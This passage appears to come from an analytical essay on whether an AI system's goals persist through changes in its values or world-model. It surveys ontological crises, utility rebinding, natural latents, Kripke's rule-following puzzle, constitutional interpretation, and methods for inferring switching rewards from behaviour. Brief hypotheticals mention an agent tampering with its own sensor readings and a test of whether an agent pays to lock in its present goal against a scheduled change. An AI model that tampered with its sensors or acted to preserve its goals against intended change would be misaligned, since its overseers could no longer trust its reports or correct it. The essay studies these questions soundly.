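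If Maya takes the course in this spirit, her original score for opera is provisional, and she thinks it is probably too low. Her later score of 12 then partly answers a question she already had. On this account, she can pursue a single project throughout the change in her values, although she can't fully state its objective until she has made progress. This doesn't apply to every change of values. The user in the conspiracy example wasn't trying to learn to appreciate conspiracy theories, even if he is grateful for them later.

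A DR-MDP cannot directly represent this difference, because its reward functions evaluate actions and outside states but not changes from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that adding such evaluations might help. The evaluations would have to represent wishes like that of Pettigrew's Giang, who values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but would like to value seriousness a little less and frivolity a little more. Diana might likewise dislike being nudged but still want to become someone who exercises, whereas the user in his natural state has no wish to become a believer. If the model included these wishes, the two cases would no longer be mathematically identical, and a single standard could permit the nudge but not the conversion.

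## What stays the same when a goal is reinterpreted?

A *reinterpretation* changes what people or systems take a goal to mean but leaves its statement the same, unlike Maya's music course, which would change what she wants. The building crew reinterpreted its brief when it came to expect heat and light in the "finished" house the brief asked for. Nobody edited the brief, so this differs from overwriting a goal variable. One could say the crew found out what the brief had required all along, or that it replaced one goal with another.

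The most precise work on this question is about changes of *ontology*, the set of things and states a system uses to model the world and express its goals.

### A corridor with one more position

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent later adopts quantum physics, and its new model contains no atoms in the old sense. The old goal then gives no score to any state in the new model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) called this an *ontological crisis*. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid the crisis, because the readings don't depend on the agent's model. De Blanc rejected this because builders care about the room itself, and the agent might tamper with the readings.

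His own method looks for a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so that a new state s corresponds to each old state r with some probability φ(r | s). The utility of the new state is then an average of old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r), summed over all old states r

To find φ, de Blanc pairs it with a second map from old states to new ones. If the pair is good, we can translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that result back to get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and for predictions of what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A program then searches for the pair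 of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The second column of the table gives the map that the program found, and the others give the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for two other goals the agent might have had:

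| New position | Old position | Goal: right end | Goal: old position 3 | Goal: old position 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same. The agent still walks right until it reaches the end, and the longer corridor adds at most one step.

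A goal at old position 3 carries over less well. In the old corridor, "one step from the right end" and "two steps from the left end" described the same place. In the new corridor, they describe positions 4 and 3. The map gives full credit to position 4 and about half credit to position 3, although the original goal gave no reason to prefer either description.

This affects what the agent does. It can't stand still at an inner position, because every action moves it. In the old corridor it could be at its goal only every other step, for an average utility of 0.5, and it didn't matter which neighbouring position it used in between. In the new corridor, pacing between positions 4 and 5 also averages 0.5, but pacing between 4 and 3 averages 0.748. The translation alone gives the agent a reason to prefer position 3 to position 5.

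The goal of being at either inner position carries over almost perfectly, since all three inner positions now score about 1. Goals seem to carry over when they depend on distinctions found in both models, such as the one between the ends and the middle.

De Blanc's search found several local optima, which are maps that no small change improves, and he reported the best result of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a different optimum might acquire a different goal from the same evidence. He also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is roughly true of the old positions, but the new middle position is recovered only 28% of the time. The method works only for models with finitely many states and the same actions and sensors, and it becomes impractical for large ones. De Blanc called it ad hoc and hoped that others would find something better.

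### Rescuing a goal

The LessWrong page *ontology identification* describes a *diamond maximizer*, an imagined agent that turns as much matter as it can into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since diamond is made of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others. But suppose the designers know chemistry but not nuclear physics, and write a utility function that treats carbon atoms as basic objects without parts.

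Experiments then make the agent 99.9% sure that atoms have nuclei. It gives the other 0.1% to the hypothesis that a giant computer built from partless atoms is simulating everything the agent sees. The world contains something the agent counts as diamond only if that hypothesis is true. Its choices therefore depend entirely on the 0.1%, and it ignores the diamonds in front of it. Its designers would want it to conclude that a carbon atom is an atom with six protons in its nucleus, and carry on. The page calls this *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a general formula for it.

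In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky proposed that if something we value turns out to be made of certain parts, we should by default value those parts, in that arrangement, the way we valued the whole. Suppose people valued warmth for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this default, they would accept that this motion is real heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters, rather than despair that the universe contains no heat.

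He acknowledged that this is a recommendation and doesn't follow from the physics. Someone who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as someone who went on valuing it. His argument is meant for people who haven't yet decided, and it relies on the idea that it makes little sense to end up valuing nothing. The argument is persuasive, but since both responses are consistent, an agent can't show that it has kept its goal just by showing that its new goal is coherent.

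The default also fails when a concept turns out to cover several things. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two more neutrons. Whether it counts as carbon can matter even though only about one carbon atom in a trillion in the atmosphere is carbon-14, because an optimizer looks for easy ways to satisfy its goal. A diamond maximizer that had used up the ordinary carbon could make carbon-14 by bombarding nitrogen with neutrons, so whether it converted the nitrogen would depend on whether carbon-14 counted. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether chimpanzees are persons. We may know everything about their brains and still have to decide how much to care about them.

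In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth considers a system that tries to serve someone else's goals. People mostly value *latent variables*, which they infer instead of observing directly. For example, they value other people's happiness, and wouldn't be satisfied if others only looked happy. But a latent variable may correspond to nothing in the world. If a woman values the happiness of ghosts, a system that uses her model of the world will make bad predictions, but her goal may be undefined in a better model.

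In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski imagines someone who values honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in order to please the ghosts of their ancestors. After learning that there are no ghosts, the person might keep all those values, drop all the ones justified by ghosts, or keep only those they would have held anyway. The person may not trust their first reaction, and might want help thinking it through.

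Demski therefore doubts that a helper should always use the best available translation, since there may be no good one. He suggests that it should use whatever model tracks what the person it is helping cares about, judged by her own standards. For example, a patient who thinks of depression as a single condition may trust a psychiatrist who sees it as a cluster of problems that reinforce one another, and may accept his judgement over her own about whether she is depressed. The person's standards guide the helper better than structural similarity between two models does, but only if she has standards that apply to the new case.

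### Which concepts carry over?

Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because the other features of death accompanied it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) points out that a police robot using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. The paper calls it *model splintering* when features that used to occur together no longer do, and the concept that relied on them stops working. *Concept extrapolation* is extending the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. For death, the result was a definition based on the brain.

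Some concepts have more than one successor. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, a coauthor of that paper, gives the example of temperature. Physicists now define it by how energy changes with entropy, and the study of how people feel hot and cold also descends from the old concept. He suggests that when features that used to occur together separate, a system should list the goals it might have. Suppose a program earns reward for pictures of smiling people, which all carry the word "happy". Once it can change the text, it should recognize that its goal could concern either the faces or the word. Armstrong thinks how well this can work is mainly an experimental question.

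*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which a concept is guaranteed to carry over from one agent to another. Two agents make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for the whole connection between X₁ and X₂, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about one from the other. The first agent's latent variable is *natural* if it can also be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Wentworth and Lorell proved that the first agent can be sure of computing her variable from whatever variable the other agent uses if and only if hers is natural.

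Temperature is their standard example. Suppose we take two samples of air from opposite ends of a room that has reached an even temperature. We can work out the temperature from either sample, and once we know it, the details of one sample don't help us predict the other. The other agent's variable must contain all the information that the samples share, so it must include the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because the other agent could use X₁ or X₂ as its latent variable, and the first agent's variable has to be computable from either.

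The bias of a coin doesn't meet the condition exactly. If X₁ and X₂ are two batches of flips, the bias explains why they resemble each other, but neither batch is enough to determine it precisely. Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds approximately when a variable nearly meets the conditions.

A thermostat's goal could therefore survive a change in physical theory, as long as the old and new theories agreed about the samples. But natural latent variables don't always exist. Also, De Blanc's agent changed its model because the old one made wrong predictions, so the theorem would apply only to whatever the two models still agreed on. And the theorem guarantees only that the agent can find temperature in the new model, not that it will attach its old goal to that temperature.

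*Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation* (McFadzean, 2025), a self-published paper that lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a coauthor, generalizes this last point. It claims to prove that no amount of learning or intelligence guarantees a fixed goal, because accurate predictions don't determine which parts of a model the goal refers to. The argument relies heavily on the premise that a goal's meaning depends on the model, and it doesn't show that every goal is unstable. But the paper is right that something other than accurate prediction has to connect a goal to a new model.

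### Can past use settle a new case?

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both rules, so what makes 125 the correct answer? You could say you meant to count two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

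Every goal has been applied to only finitely many cases, so its past uses fit more than one interpretation. The agent in the four-position corridor, for example, had never been anywhere that could show which description of the third position was its goal.

Kripke objected to the natural reply that you meant addition because you were disposed to answer 125. He argued that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so nobody has dispositions about them. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit. If meaning were just disposition, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be correctly following a different rule.

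David Lewis argued that some meanings are more *natural* than others because they follow divisions in the world, and that this helps make them the correct interpretation. Addition, for example, is more natural than Kripke's quaddition. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem similarly identifies concepts that the structure of the environment favours. But "six protons" and "six protons and six neutrons" are both natural categories, so naturalness doesn't settle whether a diamond maximizer should count carbon-14.

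Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, relies on the community. We say that someone means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough. This works for a pupil learning arithmetic, but it helps little when the whole community meets a new case, as doctors did with the first patients whose hearts kept beating on a ventilator after their brains had died.

John McDowell replied that the sceptic wrongly assumes that understanding a rule always requires interpreting it. Wittgenstein wrote that there is a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation, which we show in how we apply it. This explains why nobody hesitates over 68 + 57, but it is less useful when well-trained people apply the same rule differently.

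The sceptic's argument threatens some claims about optimizing systems more than others. Flint's definition concerns where a system tends to go, which depends on its dispositions. We can predict that the agent with a goal at old position 3 will pace between positions 4 and 3 without deciding what the goal originally meant. It is harder to say whether that is the right place by its old goal. Kripke made the same point about machines. If a calculator answers 5, we can't tell from its wiring alone whether it is a broken adding machine or a working quadding machine.

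### A fixed text with changing applications

Courts face this problem regularly, and legal theorists have worked out detailed answers to it. The Eighth Amendment to the United States Constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". A year earlier, Congress had authorized whipping for theft. If a state brought back whipping today, a judge would have to decide what "cruel" refers to. The table compares three answers, on the assumption that whipping really is cruel:

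| What "cruel" refers to | Whipping in 1791 | Whipping today | Whipping if public opinion came to favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people considered cruel in 1791 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| What people consider cruel at the time | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| What is in fact cruel | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

*Originalists* hold that the meaning of a law was fixed when it was adopted. Their best-known advocate, Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, defended the first answer. He argued that the amendment would otherwise not protect anyone from a future generation with more brutal views. This is a good objection to the second answer, under which public opinion acts as a goal variable. But Scalia admitted in 1989 that he couldn't imagine upholding a law that imposed flogging.

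The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended something like the third answer. He distinguished a *concept*, such as cruelty, from a *conception*, a particular view of what the concept includes. A father who tells his children to treat people fairly wants them to be fair, even if they later realize that some of his examples were unfair. In the same way, the amendment's framers prohibited cruelty, and their opinion that whipping was acceptable could be mistaken. This reading also protects against a more brutal generation, provided that judges recognize cruelty better than the public does. Originalists doubt that judges do, and ask why unelected judges should decide.

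Some originalists accept part of Dworkin's distinction. Jack Balkin argues that judges are bound by the original meaning of the words but not by how people at the time expected them to apply. The Constitution promises to protect the states against "domestic violence", which in the eighteenth century meant riots and uprisings. Applying the phrase to violence in the home would confuse that meaning with the modern one. But applying "cruel" to whipping may only correct an earlier mistake about what counts as cruel, without changing the word's meaning. Armstrong's example of a successful extrapolation, from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, also depends on reading the words as a principle rather than as a list of the people the writers had in mind.

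Dworkin compared judges to novelists who each write one chapter of the same book. Each new chapter has to fit the earlier ones and make the whole book as good as it can be. Having to fit earlier decisions can make the result depend on the order in which cases arise. Suppose a town bans "vehicles" from its park, an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, and each object gets a score from 0 to 10 for how much it resembles a car. Roller skates score 0 and are allowed, cars score 10 and are banned, and the court decides each new case by following the earlier case with the closest score.

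The order of the cases can reverse the results even when the text and the court's method stay the same. A bicycle scores 4 and a moped 6. If the bicycle comes first, the court allows it because it is closer to the skates, and then allows the moped because it is closer to the bicycle than to a car. If the moped comes first, the court bans it because it is closer to a car, and then bans the bicycle because it is closer to the moped.

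Dworkin's judge can avoid this by asking what principle best justifies the ban. If it is to keep motor traffic away from children, the judge bans the moped and allows the bicycle, whichever case comes first. But if keeping the park quiet for walkers fits the earlier decisions equally well, another judge might ban the bicycle for its bell. Dworkin thought even hard cases usually have a right answer. His critics reply that judges often choose according to their own values.

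### Discovery or replacement?

One test, drawn from the park example, is whether people who meet the same cases in a different order reach the same reading of the goal. If they do, it is reasonable to say that they discovered what the goal required. If the reading depends on the order, or on where a search program happened to stop, the original goal didn't determine it.

Another test is whether the agent would have accepted the new reading beforehand if it had known the relevant facts. Its later approval is weaker evidence, because people tend to find a reading obvious once they have adopted it. Nineteenth-century doctors who saw a patient walk out of hospital after her heart had stopped would hardly have insisted that she was dead, but they might well have disagreed about a patient with a dead brain and a beating heart. The modern concept of death therefore seems to be partly a discovery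 and partly a decision.

Such a decision needn't replace the goal, because the old goal may not have covered the case. A diamond maximizer that decides to count carbon-14 adds comparisons to its ranking without reversing any earlier ones, much as two friends can agree to fill a gap in their preferences. The goal is better described as replaced when the new reading reverses an old comparison and no new fact explains why.

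If a programmer fixes the rule for translating goals before switching the agent on, as de Blanc proposed, the agent has a single objective throughout, and each reinterpretation is an output of that rule. The goal is then stable, but the rule can still mistranslate it. The agent that paces between positions 4 and 3 is following its rule exactly, even if the programmer wanted it two steps from the left end.

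The crew may have replaced its goal or corrected a mistake about it. It counted an unwired house as finished in the first month but not in the sixth, though everyone knew all along that the house had no wiring. Suppose the clients had always said that they would move in for the winter. If the crew would have admitted, when reminded of this in the first month, that a house without heat wouldn't do, then its early use of "finished" was a mistake that it later corrected. If it would have called the house finished anyway, its goal changed. An observer who saw only the building work could describe the change either way.

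## Can behaviour reveal what a changing system is optimizing for?

The building crew may have changed its goal or corrected a mistake, and its work fits both explanations. Observers of any system face a similar difficulty, because every behaviour fits at least one goal. For example, if a leaf blows across a yard, we can rank its positions by how late it reaches them, so that it moves up the ranking until it comes to rest at the top. If a system returns to an earlier state, we can instead rank whole histories and put the one that happened at the top.

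This is the *triviality objection*. The researchers at Dovetail don't consider it a serious threat, but they accept in *Defining optimization* that a good definition has to deal with it.

### Which rankings should count?

Flint raised the objection in the discussion below his essay, after Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, suggested defining an optimizing system by a ranking of states that it moves up instead of a set of target states. Flint replied that every system would then qualify, because someone can always invent a ranking to fit. The definition could be limited to rankings with a compact description, or to those more compact than rival explanations, but Flint found this "quite dicey".

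Ngo answered with the example of a rock in a box, in an otherwise empty universe. Someone moves the rock outside the box, and nothing else happens. Ngo doubted that any ranking except one that ranks all states equally would make this an optimizing system. Flint agreed that an equal ranking fits, and compared it to a target that contains every state. Such a target is as large as its basin, so the degree of optimization is zero.

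The rock shows how a disturbance can help rule out rankings. If "in the box" ranked higher, the rock should go back in after someone takes it out, and if "outside" ranked higher, it should have left by itself. Nudging the leaf also refutes the ranking we invented for it, because the leaf then comes to rest somewhere else. We could rescue that ranking only by adding an entry for every possible nudge, which would make it about as long as a record of everything the leaf might do. This is a good reason to ask for compact rankings.

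Another reader pointed out that target sets need a similar restriction, since otherwise any states a system ends up in could count as its target. Flint's definition avoids this by requiring the target to be small. The reader wondered whether a small target and a simple ranking were two forms of the same requirement, but Flint objected that the simplest ranking treats every state as equal.

He also mentioned ranking states by their entropy, which is roughly their disorder. This ranking is short, and every closed physical system tends to climb it. But almost all states have nearly the maximum entropy, so reaching one counts for almost no bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Climbing a ranking therefore seems to count as optimization only if the ranking is short and only a small share of states are near the top.

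### What counts as the system?

Both properties depend on how we describe the system. One reader of Flint's essay noticed that we can make a basin as large as we like by adding variables that do nothing. The square-root program has 301 possible rounded estimates, so reaching the right one scores 8.2 bits. Suppose a programmer adds ten useless on-off switches and a line that turns them all off at every step. The basin is now 1,024 times as large and the target is the same size, so the program scores 18.2 bits even though it is no better at finding square roots.

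The same thing can happen without trickery. A program that keeps setting a variable to zero scores 8 bits if the variable is 8 bits long and 64 if it is 64 bits long, though the second job is hardly more difficult. The reader suggested using the simplest adequate set of states, but observers may disagree about which set that is. The problem matters less when we compare two systems, or one system before and after a change, using a list of variables we chose beforehand.

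What a system appears to optimize for also depends on where we draw its boundary. Flint doesn't count satellites as optimizing systems, but another commenter replied that a satellite in low orbit gradually sinks because of drag, and so tends toward a pile of wreckage on the ground. It will end up there from a wide range of orbits and after most pushes. But many satellites carry thrusters that return them to a chosen orbit. The target is that orbit if we count the thrusters as part of the system and drag as a perturbation, and the wreckage if we do the reverse.

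The choice isn't entirely free, because one of the two forces prevails. The satellite stays up while its thrusters have fuel and comes down once they run out. The observer therefore also has to choose a period, since the satellite may have one target over ten years and another over fifty. *Defining optimization* makes the related point that optimization can only be temporary in systems that eventually pass through all their possible states.

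### Goals and mistakes

Suppose the observer has settled these choices and can predict what the system will do in every situation. It is still hard to say what the system wants, because it may be bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. A pair explains the observed policy π if

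p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner would produce π when given that reward function. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Whatever a helper does without making assumptions about the planner, some possible reward function would make its loss at least half the greatest possible loss.

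The usual remedy is Occam's razor, or preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three unhelpful pairs come out very short:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π chooses, 0 for any other |
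| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π chooses, 0 for any other |

Each of these three pairs adds only a few instructions to a program for π. No pair can be much shorter than that program, because running the planner on the reward produces π, so these three are close to the shortest possible. Every pair also has a reversed version, in which the agent has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as the original agent pursues its goal well. For example, a person who skilfully seeks company behaves exactly like one who hates company and always does what they like least.

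Armstrong and Mindermann say the planner-reward pair that people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of each bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. If an agent always chooses well, observing it in more environments can narrow down its goals, but if it makes mistakes, the extra observations may not separate those mistakes from its goals.

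One critic replied that the argument proves too much, because it would also imply that we couldn't use Occam's razor to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by initial conditions and laws, and an unhelpful explanation could have empty initial conditions and one law that lists every event. The critic added that a complicated explanation can still be the shortest one available. If the shortest program for someone's behaviour runs their real planner on their real goals, each unhelpful pair of planner and goals has to contain that program plus something extra.

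Armstrong answered that physicists with unlimited data and computing power would eventually finish their work, but someone who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of that person's actions were mistakes. Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves, for example that they would be exercising instead of watching television if they were more rational. Armstrong replied that we first have to decide whether such statements are true.

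The critic seems right that nobody has shown the reasonable pair to be longer than the others, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves present this part as a conjecture. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because it needs only a few more instructions than the original, so a preference for short programs counts only weakly against it. In physics, two negations that cancel out would do no harm, because the predictions stay the same. But someone who wants to help a person needs to know the goal by itself, and the reversed pair gives the opposite of that goal.

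Like Kripke's doubt about rules, this problem affects claims about what a system is optimizing for more than claims about where it will end up, because all the pairs that explain a policy predict the same response to every disturbance.

### A courier that switches

Suppose a delivery robot goes to village A on each of the first 50 days and to village B on each of the next 50. Describing it as choosing a destination freely each day takes 100 bits, one per day. Describing it as having two goals and one switch takes about 8 bits, one for which village comes first and 6.6 for which of the 99 possible dates the switch falls on.

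The saving is good evidence that the courier's behaviour is organized around two destinations. Only 200 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences have at most one switch, so a courier that chose at random would almost never produce one. The evidence weakens as the switches become more frequent. If we already know the number of switches, describing the sequence takes about 27 bits for five switches, 70 for twenty and 96 for fifty. Stating the number as well brings the total for fifty switches to more than 100 bits, so the description is no shorter than a list of each day's destination.

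However, the short description doesn't show that the courier's goal changed. The courier could have had the time-indexed objective "A until day 50, then B" from the start. Describing this objective takes the same two pieces of information as describing a change of goal, the order of the villages and the date, so the two descriptions are about equally long. We can use Occam's razor to infer that the courier switched villages once, but not to determine whether its goal changed or it was following a plan.

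The courier may instead have wanted to go to B from the beginning and taken 50 days to find the road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents like this, whose behaviour changes because they are still learning. Its method estimates an agent's reward function from a small number of the paths the agent takes at different stages of its learning.

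Ordinary disturbances help with some of these questions. If a tree falls across the road to A on day 10 and the courier finds a way around it, A is its target that day. If someone sets its calendar forward to day 60 and it leaves for B, the date controls its destination and it already knows the road to B. But we would expect both results whether the date changes the courier's goal or is part of an objective that never changes.

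A better test makes the courier choose between its present goal and the later switch. Suppose it has been through several 100-day rounds, so the observer knows that the switch is coming. On day 10 the observer offers to install a lock that will keep sending the courier to A after day 50. Let each remaining day that satisfies the courier's present goal be worth 1 to it, and let the lock cost 5. There are 41 days from day 10 to day 50, and another 50 after that:

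| The courier's goal on day 10 | Expected value if it declines | Expected value if it pays |
|---|---|---|
| A every day | 41 | 91 − 5 = 86 |
| A until day 50, then B | 91 | 41 − 5 = 36 |
| A today, with no concern for later days | 1 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| A every day, but it doesn't foresee the switch | 91 | 91 − 5 = 86 |

Only the courier in the first row pays for the lock. If the courier buys the lock, its goal on day 10 already covers the days after day 50 and favours A then. That is strong evidence against the time-indexed objective, since a courier with that objective would be paying to spoil its own plan. Declining doesn't show which goal the courier has, because it would decline with any of the other three goals and might have other reasons for not defending the first.

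The observer can learn more by making the opposite offer. Suppose a courier learns that its usual switch will fail this time unless it pays 5. A courier with the time-indexed objective pays, because it expects 86 if the switch works and 41 if it doesn't. None of the other three couriers pays. A courier that refuses both offers may care only about today, or may not have understood either offer.

Both tests assume that the courier chooses reasonably well by its own standards. A courier that wanted to stay away from A and always chose its worst option would also buy the lock. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, each offer is one more environment. An extra environment can distinguish two goals if we hold the planner fixed, but it can't show that we have the right planner.

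### Looking inside

An observer might avoid some of these difficulties by examining the courier's program. *Learning human preferences* calls knowledge of a system's full input-output behaviour *black-box* knowledge. *White-box* knowledge also includes the system's internal parts and how they connect, and *structured white-box* knowledge adds what those parts do, such as which part stores preferences. Ngo preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs instead of the outcomes it reaches. In his first attempt at a definition, an optimizer plans toward a goal using abstractions, though he noted that this would exclude evolution.

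Suppose the courier's program contains a line that sets the destination to A if the day is 50 or earlier and to B otherwise. We could read this line as a fixed schedule or as an instruction that changes the goal. To decide, we have to know how the rest of the program uses the line. When the courier works out on day 10 how good day 60 would be, it could use the destination stored on day 10, A, or the one the line will give on day 60, B. It would buy the lock only if it used A.

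The program may also never work out the value of later days. It would then just follow the line each morning, and there might be no answer to whether it has one goal or two. One reader raised a similar worry about structured white-box knowledge, asking what happens if no part of a program corresponds to preferences. Access to the program helps most when the system plans ahead.

### Inferring rewards that change

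*Inverse reinforcement learning* methods estimate a reward function from behaviour. Most assume that the agent chooses well apart from some random variation, an assumption about the planner that Occam's razor can't supply. Earlier methods usually looked for one fixed reward function, but some newer ones allow it to change.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the explanation of a policy with the fewest switches between reward functions. Their algorithm works backward from the last step, extending each stretch for as long as one fixed reward function can explain the behaviour in it, then records a switch and starts a new stretch. They prove that no other explanation of the same policy has fewer switches.

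They tested it on agents in a 5 × 5 grid that moved for 50 steps while their reward function switched five times. The table gives averages over ten sets of reward functions:

| Data available | Switches found, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The exact policy | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 runs | 5.0 |
| 1,000,000 runs | 3.5 |
| 200,000 runs | 1.1 |

The algorithm never found more switches than there were. With less data, it has to allow for larger errors in its estimate of the policy, so a simpler explanation fits. An observer who relies on Occam's razor will therefore tend to think that goals are more stable than they are. Even a million runs were not enough to find every switch, though they would give 40,000 observations of each square at each step if the agents visited all 25 squares equally often. Most observers could collect far less data than this, and the courier's 100 days count as only one run.

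The courier's pattern is much easier to see because it has only two destinations and no random variation. But even perfect data wouldn't tell this algorithm whether the courier's goal changed, because Shehab and colleagues treat the changing reward as a time-indexed objective. They assume that at every step the agent takes all its future rewards into account, including those after a switch.

*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, an agent switches at random between several possible intentions, and plans as if its current intention will last. When applied to mice exploring a labyrinth, the method predicted their movements better than an earlier method by Ashwood and colleagues, in which goals change gradually. The paper concludes that sudden switches describe this kind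 of decision-making better than gradual change.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sudden switches. In a simulated grid, Zhu and colleagues' method was more accurate even when both methods could use only one intention, so some of its advantage seems to come from how it estimates rewards. The data can favour one number of intentions over another, but the researchers choose the number themselves, depending on how much detail they want, so the number of goals they attribute to a mouse partly reflects that choice.

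The two models predict different behaviour if a switch takes time to carry out. Suppose the courier needs two full days to travel from A to B, and a day at B is worth twice as much as a day at A. A courier with a time-indexed objective should leave A after day 48 to be at B on day 51, trading two days at A for two at B. A courier that plans as if its present goal will last stays at A through day 50 and arrives at B on day 53. If the observer knows what the days are worth and that the courier plans well, an early departure is evidence that it was already planning for B before the switch.

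## Do measures of goal-directedness work when goals change?

The courier's early departure for B is evidence about which goal it has, but we can also ask to what extent it has a goal at all. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains or predicts behaviour. Although it comes in degrees, the simplest measures of it can work poorly for systems with mixed or unstable goals, because they compare behaviour with one fixed goal. A courier that serves two goals perfectly in turn may score no better than one that tosses a coin.

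### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways to predict what a thing will do. The *physical stance* relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it would believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. A chess player can expect a chess program to take an undefended queen, though nobody could predict the move from the currents in the program's circuits. In Dennett's view, we are justified in saying that something has goals to the extent that this helps us predict it.

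*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so physics explains the fall better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "turn on the heat when the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple. For a program that plays the board game Go, "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of the numbers that determine its moves, even if the program picks each move without looking ahead.

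### Agents or devices?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four balloons. If it is a *device*, it chooses each move from its previous move and whatever is in the cell in front of it. If it is an *agent*, it heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some rate of mistakes. The observer doesn't know the device's rule or the agent's goal and error rate, so the calculation averages over the possibilities. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

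P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) ÷ [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability. Lower numbers mean better predictions, and a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent with one goal | Agent that may switch goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | – |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | – |
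| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | – |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1 | 30.3 |

The last row shows that the result depends heavily on which goals we allow. The device explanation is clearly better if the triangle can have only one goal, but the agent explanation is better by an even larger margin if the goal can switch.

Each switch adds a penalty to the score, which keeps this explanation from fitting every path. At step t, the method gives a switch a probability of 1/(t + 1), so a switch at step 50 among four goals adds about ln 51 + ln 4 = 5.3. Predicting one of four moves correctly lowers the score by at most ln 4 = 1.4 compared with guessing, so the new goal has to last for at least four moves to offset the penalty. A triangle that changed goals every two or three moves would not look like an agent, however well it pursued each goal.

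A composite goal, such as staying close to both the red and the blue balloon, isn't on the list of four. We could add it, along with many other mixtures, but each goal would then start with a smaller prior probability. With 400 equally likely goals instead of four, the right one's score worsens by ln 100 = 4.6. The random path shows the effect of an incomplete list. Guessing each move with equal probability would score 138.6, better than either explanation, but the method still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device. A low probability of being an agent can therefore mean that the system has no goal or that its goal isn't on the list.

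### Would it act differently?

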